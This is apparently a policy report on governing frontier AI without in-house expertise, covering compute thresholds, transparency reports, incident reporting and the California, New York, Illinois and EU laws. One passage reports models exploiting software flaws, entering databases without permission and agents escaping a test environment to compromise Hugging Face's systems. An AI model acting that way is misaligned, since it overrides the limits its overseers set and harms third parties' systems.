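# Governing frontier AI without matching developers' expertise: compute thresholds, transparency, incident reporting, liability and procurement

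## Why would a government want rules it can run without AI experts?

Frontier AI governance means the laws and public policies that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, called frontier developers, train these models. Governments want to limit the severe harms the models could cause, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, but the companies know far more about their models than any public agency does. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry.

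A government can try to close its expertise gap with AI developers by hiring its own experts. It can also use low-expertise tools, which are rules that officials can apply mostly by counting, reading, receiving reports, judging cases after harm occurs or setting purchase terms, without testing AI models themselves. Their appeal is easy to see, but it takes longer to work out how much expertise they save and what drawbacks they have.

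### The knowledge gap

A developer has its own safety test results, records of how people use its products, and often a stronger model that it has not yet released. Officials mostly have what the developer chooses to tell them. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by Moritz von Knebel for the Quebec AI institute Mila, notes that public agencies' AI teams are small and hard to expand because private employers pay more.

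A government without AI experts can ask the companies for advice, but it then risks what von Knebel calls information capture. Even without lying or paying bribes, a company can bury officials in technical material or hand over only the evidence that suits it, and officials who can't check the material end up deciding on the industry's terms. One of von Knebel's examples is Boeing, which lobbied for decades for the right to certify much of its own work. That arrangement contributed to the 737 MAX disasters, in which serious safety faults went unnoticed. An example closer to AI is the European Union's expert group on AI ethics, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. The proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens were dropped from its guidelines.

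Governments often govern through helpers, and better information alone would not solve the problem of controlling them. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Competence versus control* that the qualities that make a helper useful also make it hard to control. A useful helper brings skill, credibility or staff that the government lacks, so it can do a lot of damage by refusing to cooperate. This gives it leverage over the government, which grows with its competence.

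Some writers want governments to hire more experts. In *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, published in The Regulatory Review, John Nay and Troy Paredes call for agencies to recruit computer scientists and engineers to work beside the lawyers. Both work for Norm Ai, an AI company, and worry mainly that outdated rules will hold the technology back, but their advice would help a stricter regulator just as much. Von Knebel also wants governments to build their own capacity. Governments can do this while also adopting rules that don't require AI experts, but recruiting takes years, and a legislature that wants a law now has to write one that its present staff can run.

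### Three ways to write a rule

How much a regulator must know depends a good deal on the form of the rule. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum categorize the forms it can take in a handbook chapter, *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025).

A prescriptive rule specifies how something must be done. For AI, it might list the algorithms a developer may use or forbid a particular training method. The regulator then has to know which designs are safe, which Coglianese and Crum think is hopeless for general-purpose models. These models differ in design, users keep finding new uses for them, and each use brings its own problems. Developers themselves are often surprised by what their models can do, and a regulator is unlikely to foresee more.

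A performance-based rule sets the result a company must achieve and lets the company decide how to achieve it. A government might require that a medical chatbot recommend a dangerous dose in fewer than one in 10,000 test questions. This works if officials can define and measure the harm. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders, then lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergens. A standard for accurate orders would not cover the allergen answers, where a mistake could kill someone.

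Management-based regulation requires a company to study its own risks, plan for them and act on the plan, but lets the company choose the measures. The main AI example is a duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum compare this approach to a leash, which gives a dog room to move but protects people only if someone keeps hold of it.

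A management-based rule is easy to write because the company supplies the technical content, but someone with expertise must still judge whether that content is any good. Coglianese and Crum favour this form of regulation for AI, but they conclude that AI regulators will need "top human talent", more so than regulators elsewhere.

### Five low-expertise tools

A compute threshold subjects a model or its developer to a rule once training has used more than a set number of arithmetic steps, or FLOP (floating-point operations). This count is easy to measure and serves as a proxy for risk, which is hard to measure. The threshold only determines which companies some other duty applies to.

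Transparency rules require a developer to publish its safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report on the model's uses, limits and risk assessments. Incident reporting rules require the developer to tell an authority, within a fixed time, that something dangerous has happened.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Coglianese and Crum point out that this suits a government short of knowledge, because no official has to predict whether the fault will lie in the data, the design or the training. Procurement conditions, the fifth tool, use the government's position as a customer, since a company that wants the contract has to accept the safety terms in it.

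### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

Even a government with excellent experts would have a problem of timing, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

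California faced this dilemma in 2024, when its legislature passed a demanding frontier AI bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which their working group produced, shows how fast the evidence could change. In February 2025 the developer Anthropic wrote that its next model might well need stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons. By May it had added them because it could not rule out the need. The working group published a draft in March, and in the final version in June it judged that the evidence on weapons risks and on loss of control had grown.

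The group's principle was "trust but verify". It would trust developers to use their expertise to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and would rely on outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and reports of harm after release to check them. Bommasani and colleagues based the case for verification partly on history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products, and oil companies' internal documents recorded climate risks that their public statements misrepresented. The group argued that a public that depends on an industry's own account can stay misinformed for a long time, though it was careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives.

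A law that mainly produces information is a reasonable response to the evidence dilemma. If it turns out to be mistaken, it does less damage than a law that fixes technical limits, so a legislature can pass it early and use the information to tighten or loosen the rules later. But the information alone won't prevent harm if a risk develops faster than the legislature can learn and respond.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is applying the principle, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that risks which were hypothetical a year earlier are now documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (LawAI, 2026).

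### The laws

California turned much of the working group's advice into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It has applied since January 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the attorney general enforces the law. The final text relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators, but they later removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Developers need only disclose whether they used any.

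New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, followed in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will run it. The department can write further rules, which may include additional reporting duties, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

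Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law, after California and New York, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will administer it from 1 January 2027, but developers will not have to publish a safety framework or undergo a yearly independent audit until 2028. Neither California nor New York requires audits. The three laws otherwise share a template, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a national standard in practice, since developers are unlikely to build separate models for separate states.

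The European Union's AI Act dates from June 2024 and covers far more than frontier models. Its rules for general-purpose models impose extra duties, including incident reporting, on developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. Under the Act's timetable, the duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice explains in detail how to comply. CSIS finds that the European regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

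A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Trump administration has asked Congress for a light federal law that would override them. All three states let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent.

### Where a rule still needs knowledge

Even a simple rule calls for knowledge at four points: deciding whom it covers, deciding what it requires, checking compliance, and revising it. The Illinois law is a useful example because it is meant to reduce the knowledge needed at all four.

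Coverage depends on two numbers. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and a large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An accountant can apply the revenue test, but choosing 10^26 required someone who knew roughly how training relates to capability.

The law's requirements are mostly a list of topics. A large developer's framework must address ten, including the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of internal deployment (the developer's use of its own models before or without public release). Legislators had to know enough to choose those topics, but not how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, because the law tells each developer to define that threshold for itself.

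Checking compliance is harder to simplify. A clerk can confirm in an afternoon that a framework is on the company's website and covers all ten topics, but judging whether its risk assessments are sound takes a specialist. Illinois gives part of that job to a private auditor, who must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so the law still depends on experts outside the agency. Enforcing the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also takes expertise, because the attorney general has to find out what was true to prove that a statement was false.

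From January 2029, the Illinois Act requires the state's emergency management agency to send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with any changes it recommends. The agency will therefore have to notice when a number or a definition has stopped working. New York's department can make some changes through its own rules, without waiting for the legislature, but this is quicker only if someone in the department knows what needs changing.

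### What simple rules lose

A rule that saves knowledge at these points can lose precision, adaptability or the ability to respond to new risks.

Precision is the fit between the companies or models that a rule covers and those that pose the danger. Suppose two developers train equally capable models above the Illinois threshold, one with revenue of $490 million and the other with $510 million. Illinois requires the company with the higher revenue to produce a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments and undergo an annual audit. The other company only has to report incidents and publish a basic description of its model, although its model is just as dangerous.

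A rule is adaptable if it keeps working when the technology changes but the danger stays the same. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers were getting better results by letting models use more computing power while answering, and that the training needed for a given level of performance had fallen. A threshold based on a fixed number of training operations doesn't account for either change, so a model could become as risky as those the legislature had in mind and still fall below it. The working group therefore advised governments to plan for replacing the measure as well as updating the number.

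Response to new risks means how well rules handle dangers their drafters didn't list. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves weapons, crimes a model commits without human supervision, or a model escaping control, and only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A developer that found its model could sway an election would have no duty under that definition to assess the risk. The European rules do include large-scale manipulation.

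A government can recover some of what it loses with such rules, usually by letting officials use judgement. The European Union, for example, allows the Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. This improves precision and helps when the technology changes. But to use this power, officials have to be able to tell which smaller models are dangerous, and the threshold was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

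## Can computing power show which developers to regulate?

Before a government can require safety frameworks or incident reports from frontier developers, it has to decide which companies count as frontier developers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all start with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets it at 10^25, a tenth as many. Officials can apply either threshold with simple arithmetic, as long as the developer supplies honest figures. It is harder to tell whether the threshold picks out the right companies.

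### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. That gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

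Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by 6, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold but only 38% of the states' threshold.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. The result is about 3.3 × 10^24, below both thresholds. An official who used all 671 billion by mistake would get about 6 × 10^25 and place the model above the EU threshold, so even this calculation requires a rough understanding of how the model works.

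Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are more capable. They still illustrate the arithmetic well because their developers published the inputs, which many companies don't.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can do about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching the EU threshold in a week would take about 53,000 chips.

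Real chips rarely run at full speed, so an estimate of computing power based on hardware depends on the share of full speed that the developer assumes. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, applies the EU's version of this method. For the larger model, using shares measured while training the smaller one gave a total about 2.2 times as high as assuming a flat 30%. The difference had no legal effect because the higher total was still only 4.6 × 10^23 operations, but it would decide whether the law applied to a model near a threshold. Heim and Koessler think such details rarely matter, because the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year when they wrote.

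A bigger disagreement is over which operations to count. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text. They then improve it through fine-tuning on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. The EU's AI Act counts all the training meant to make a model more capable before release, including the generation of artificial training data. California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). The broader count is now more suitable because developers get much of their progress from the later stages.

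### How many models are above each line

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models and their estimated training compute. By June 2025 it had identified 33 publicly announced models above 10^25, and 22 more that it thought were probably below but could not rule out. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, and the true figure could have been below 10^26. Epoch AI has since named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run.

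In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* extended past trends in investment and in the spread of compute across models. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It projected more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Epoch AI estimates many of these figures from test scores because the developers don't publish enough to calculate them. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator without inside information would make similar mistakes, and for now regulators rely on developers to report their own numbers.

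### Why officials like the measure

Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as developers use more compute to train it, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models that predict better also tend to perform better on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler add that a more capable model can do more damage because people can misuse it for more things and more people will depend on it.

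A developer can estimate how much computing power it will use to train a model before training starts, which gives a regulator time to ask questions before there is a model to test. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also confirm how much computing power a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer that uses less computing power to avoid regulation will usually end up with a weaker model, at least if its training methods stay the same.

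Computing power also indicates how much a developer spends. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs tens of millions of euros, so a university laboratory is unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold puts little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A small office could keep track of so few runs.

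The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that no known model had crossed that threshold at the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had combined it with a training cost above $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, and in his veto message he questioned whether a law should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

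### A first filter and its critics

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter that helps regulators find the models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model crosses the threshold might have to notify the government, test the model for dangerous abilities and assess the risks. The results, rather than the compute figure, should then determine which safety measures the model needs. A government could require some precautions from the start, but should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary.

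*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), a widely cited paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues against the whole approach. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker argues that the link between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Many techniques make a model much better while adding little or nothing to its training compute, and some apply only when people use the model. If Hooker is right, a threshold will go out of date quickly and may cover the wrong models even on the day it takes effect.

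Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks a threshold's purpose as a filter. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but argue that it can still be a useful filter even if it isn't accurate enough to choose safety measures. Better training methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires, but Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually, which would leave regulators time to adjust the threshold. They also point out that measures that track risk more closely are much harder to obtain, especially early in development.

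This defence works better for harmless models above the line than for dangerous models below it. The developer of a harmless model does some unnecessary testing, and the regulator learns that the model is harmless. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the line, so the filter gives the regulator no way to discover the mistake. The defence therefore depends on how many dangerous models fall below the line and whether the government has another way to reach them.

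### Capable models below the line, harmless ones above it

Singer and Phillips-Robins give DeepSeek as an example of what SB 53 misses. In October 2025, when they wrote, the company's latest models were below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Yet the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had found them far more vulnerable than similar American models to attacks that take over an AI agent or trick a model into ignoring its safety rules.

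The EU's line of 10^25 operations also wrongly includes some models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. That puts it above the line, although DeepSeek-V3 does better on most standard tests with about a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI also places the video generators Sora and Veo 2 above the line, though only speculatively. A video generator can produce deceptive footage, but it can't help anyone write malicious software or design a pathogen.

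Compute is also an unreliable way to rank the largest models by capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The article suggests that xAI may have lacked training methods its competitors had developed.

Some techniques let a developer build a capable model while staying below a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much compute several of these techniques save.

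In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student gets much of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. Other methods use an existing model to speed up the training of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in these ways can cut training compute by up to a factor of 10, so a student that used 5 × 10^24 operations might perform like a model that needed 5 × 10^25. They found that neither the American order nor the AI Act made clear whether the original model's compute counts if that model was below the threshold. A developer can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it, which saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch.

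California and the EU also count the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but an operation used at this stage can add more ability than one used in pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At those rates, a model pretrained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one pretrained with between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26, while its official count rose only slightly. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that the main abilities of models trained to reason step by step may no longer come from the scale of pretraining, which the thresholds were designed to capture.

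Gains from inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it, are the hardest to count. A model can work through a problem at greater length, or produce many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training. For mathematics and programming, a much larger increase in inference can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one trained with 10^26, and neither the states nor the EU would count the extra computing towards their thresholds.

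Cost limits this approach, because someone has to pay for the extra computing with every answer. A company with millions of users can't spend a thousand times as much on each of them, but a criminal with one valuable target might be willing to, as might a developer using its own model for research.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adjusting the count of computing power for each technique. For example, a regulator would allow for a saving of up to 10 times when a developer had reused another model, and would also take inference into account. These corrections would make the threshold more precise, but officials would need to know which techniques a developer had used and how much each had helped. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. The amount of inference also depends on users and can change after release, so regulators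 who counted it would lose the advantage of knowing the number in advance.

A government could instead regulate the use of models separately. Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict computing while a model is in use, and finds that 15 could build on technology already in commercial service. They work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not highly skilled. None would be adequate against a government that ran the model itself and wanted to evade them.

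### How far a fixed line drifts

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls steadily, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

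At the same rate, the requirement falls to 1/27 (3 × 3 × 3 = 27) of its original level over three years. An ability that takes 10^26 operations when a legislature passes its law takes about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both the EU line and the states' line.

The result depends heavily on the rate, which researchers disagree about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from three to 60.

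| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Reduction after three years | Compute then needed for what first took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the highest rate, a single A100 chip could do the training in about two and a half weeks. It is hard to believe that progress could continue that fast for three years, but *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based rules would probably stop working if one consumer chip were ever enough. Even at the lowest rate in the table, the compute required falls from the states' threshold almost to the EU's.

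The estimates vary partly because they depend on which models researchers compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a common scale for many tests to measure how much models' ability rose each year for a fixed amount of training compute. Its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, with a median of about 0.4.

Time may also be the wrong thing to measure progress against. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. These were the adoption of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, small developers have gained less from better methods than the yearly averages suggest. The line would then drift more slowly for them than the table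 implies, and a regulator should not expect every small company to catch up at the rate it shows.

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, it would grow 125-fold in three years. A threshold set at the size of today's largest run would then be less than 1% of the size of the largest, and it would cover many models that were no longer near the frontier.

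A fixed threshold can therefore become too high for one purpose and too low for another. A legislature that wants to cover every model that could cause a certain kind of harm has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, which *The Closing Window* recommends. One that wants to cover only the few most advanced models has to raise it as training runs grow. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. It could be raised, for instance, if experience showed that models above it pose little risk or if society became better at withstanding attacks.

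Measuring computing power cannot show which way a compute threshold should move. Someone has to decide what the law is meant to cover and then judge which models fit. In California, SB 53 gives part of that task to the Department of Technology, which must report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the state should update its definitions.

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 was meant to avoid the drift. It would have covered any model likely to perform as well on common tests as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have kept the line at a fixed level of ability, however cheap training became, but the final bill dropped this language. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the line rises as the technology improves. Both definitions adjust without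 a new law, but officials can apply them only if someone tests the models and compares the results.

### Other ways to choose

The alternatives differ most in how much officials must understand about AI to use them.

| Test | What officials do | Expertise they need | Whom it tends to miss or catch wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Check a developer's count against a number | Some, mostly to set and update the number | Misses efficient models; catches large but harmless ones |
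| Revenue | Read company accounts | Almost none about AI | Misses developers with funding but few sales |
| Research spending | Read accounts and separate AI from other research | Little about AI, more about accounting | Catches companies that spend a lot without building dangerous models |
| Capability tests | Test models, or judge the developer's tests | A great deal | Misses abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
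| Designation by a regulator | Decide case by case which models to cover | A great deal, though only for selected cases | Misses models that nobody brings to the regulator's attention |

Like the Illinois law, SB 53 applies most of its duties only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The revenue test protects small companies from costs they might struggle to bear. But a developer must meet both the revenue and compute tests before the main duties apply, so the revenue test can only shorten the list of regulated companies. It cannot add developers whose capable models fall below the compute threshold, and it excludes a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells little, even if it trains one of the largest models in the world.

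A test based on research spending would include that laboratory. It could also reflect work that the count for a single model may leave out. According to Transformer, leading developers now use a great deal of computing for experiments to find efficient training methods before they commit to a large run. If a law covered everything such a company built, the company could not avoid regulation by distilling its best model into a smaller one. But a spending test might still miss a small developer that used someone else's methods or models, and it would not show which of a company's models was dangerous.

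Capability tests measure danger more directly than computing power does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on compute, capability and risk, and finds that each is more relevant than the last but harder to use. In aviation, a mature industry, American guidance sets a risk threshold by saying that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to support a rule like that, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They recommend compute only as an initial filter, because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists.

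Companies already set capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, but a government could not simply copy them into law. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds of three leading developers. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's were based on what a model could do, while Google DeepMind's was based on how much extra harm it might enable. A model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had removed its cyber category in February 2026. The companies also often rely on private tests, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

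Anterola and colleagues then tried to set common thresholds. They produced an illustrative one for cyberattacks, using many assumptions of their own. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any threshold. If specialists can't yet set one, an agency with few experts is unlikely to do better.

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* lets the European Commission designate models below the EU's compute line as posing systemic risk. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if tests and other technical evidence show that it has "high impact capabilities", and exceeding the compute line only creates a presumption that it does. To designate a model below the line, the Commission has to decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. For the kind of model that runs AI agents, the Commission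 says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, and training compute doesn't measure either of them.

California's rule covers only developers that meet two conditions, whereas in the EU any one of several routes is enough. The EU can therefore regulate a distilled model, or one that becomes dangerous through heavy computing when it is used. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. A developer with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and officials then have to defend their judgement to a company that knows the model better than they do.

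Caputo doubts that the Commission will use its judgement as freely as the law allows. The AI Office doesn't have the staff to examine every general-purpose model, so the compute threshold is likely to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. Until now, officials could cope by looking closely at whatever a few well-known companies released. Caputo expects many more companies to produce frontier models if progress no longer depends on enormous pretraining runs. The Commission would then have to find the dangerous models with little help from the compute threshold.

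## What do mandatory transparency reports tell a government?

Most of what the law requires of a developer above the compute threshold is documentation. California, New York and the EU all require a written account of how the company handles severe risks. They differ mainly in who can read it.

### What developers must write, and for whom

The main document in California is the safety framework, which SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish and which must cover ten topics (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company must explain how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

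Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new model, at or before release. Those with revenue of $500 million or less need to give only basic product information: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. Developers can put all of this in the system card, a technical document that many of them already publish with a model.

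Developers don't have to report publicly on a model until they make it available to others. While a model remains internal, large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may read them.

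Earlier drafts would have let the public see the assessments of internal models too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis given to legislators shortly before the final vote, lists the removal of this access among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The final law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and publish anonymized findings about them each year. It also requires an official to keep the summaries of internal risks secure, but it doesn't require anyone to assess them or publish findings about them.

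New York's RAISE Act requires much the same documents, and the state's new AI office can add to the requirements by writing rules. California's emergency office has no such general power, so changing the required contents there would take a new law.

In the EU, officials see much more than the public does. A developer that signs the Code of Practice gives the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of adopting it, and a model report by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. In the model report, the developer has to justify its decision to go ahead, including why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. California requires only summaries of the assessments and their results. Signatories to the EU code have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary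 to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| Document | Who can read it | When the developer provides it |
|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | The public, apart from redactions | Permanently online; material changes within 30 days |
| California: transparency report | The public, apart from redactions | At or before a model's release |
| California: summary of risks from internal use | A few state officials | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
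| EU Code: safety framework | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Within five business days of adopting it |
| EU Code: model report | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary | By the time the model goes on the market, with some extensions |

These choices affect who has to supply the expertise. California can manage with few specialists if researchers, journalists and rival companies read the public documents and complain about what they find. The AI Office receives better evidence, but fewer outsiders can help interpret it, so the office needs more experts of its own.

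### Holding a company to its own promises

SB 53 saves officials work by letting each company write the standard that it must meet. A large developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can sue if it breaks either rule. In principle, the attorney general's staff only have to compare what the company promised with what it did, without deciding how dangerous a model may be.

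Employees can help with that comparison. The law protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. Legislators removed the protection for contractors when they narrowed the bill.

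This is the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Crum favour for AI. They point out that a fixed rule works only when the things it covers are similar and cause problems for reasons that regulators understand. For example, if a government forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model could still learn to discriminate by using postal codes that correlate with race. The ban could even stop developers from checking for the problem. Requiring developers to look for discrimination and correct it leaves the search to the people who have the data and can run the tests.

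Coglianese and Crum also apply the idea to a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car hit a woman crossing a road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but could not classify her consistently. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have called for more testing at night, which could have prevented the crash. But this depends on the reviewer, because a plan that omitted night-time testing would have looked complete to anyone who didn't think to ask about it.

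Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions" and produce plans that change nothing. They therefore want audits by regulators or third parties, and stricter duties where a system has caused trouble before, such as more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or a requirement that the regulator approve the company's plan. SB 53 includes none of these measures, and its duties for a large developer are the same whether or not the developer has a history of accidents.

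### The easy-standard problem

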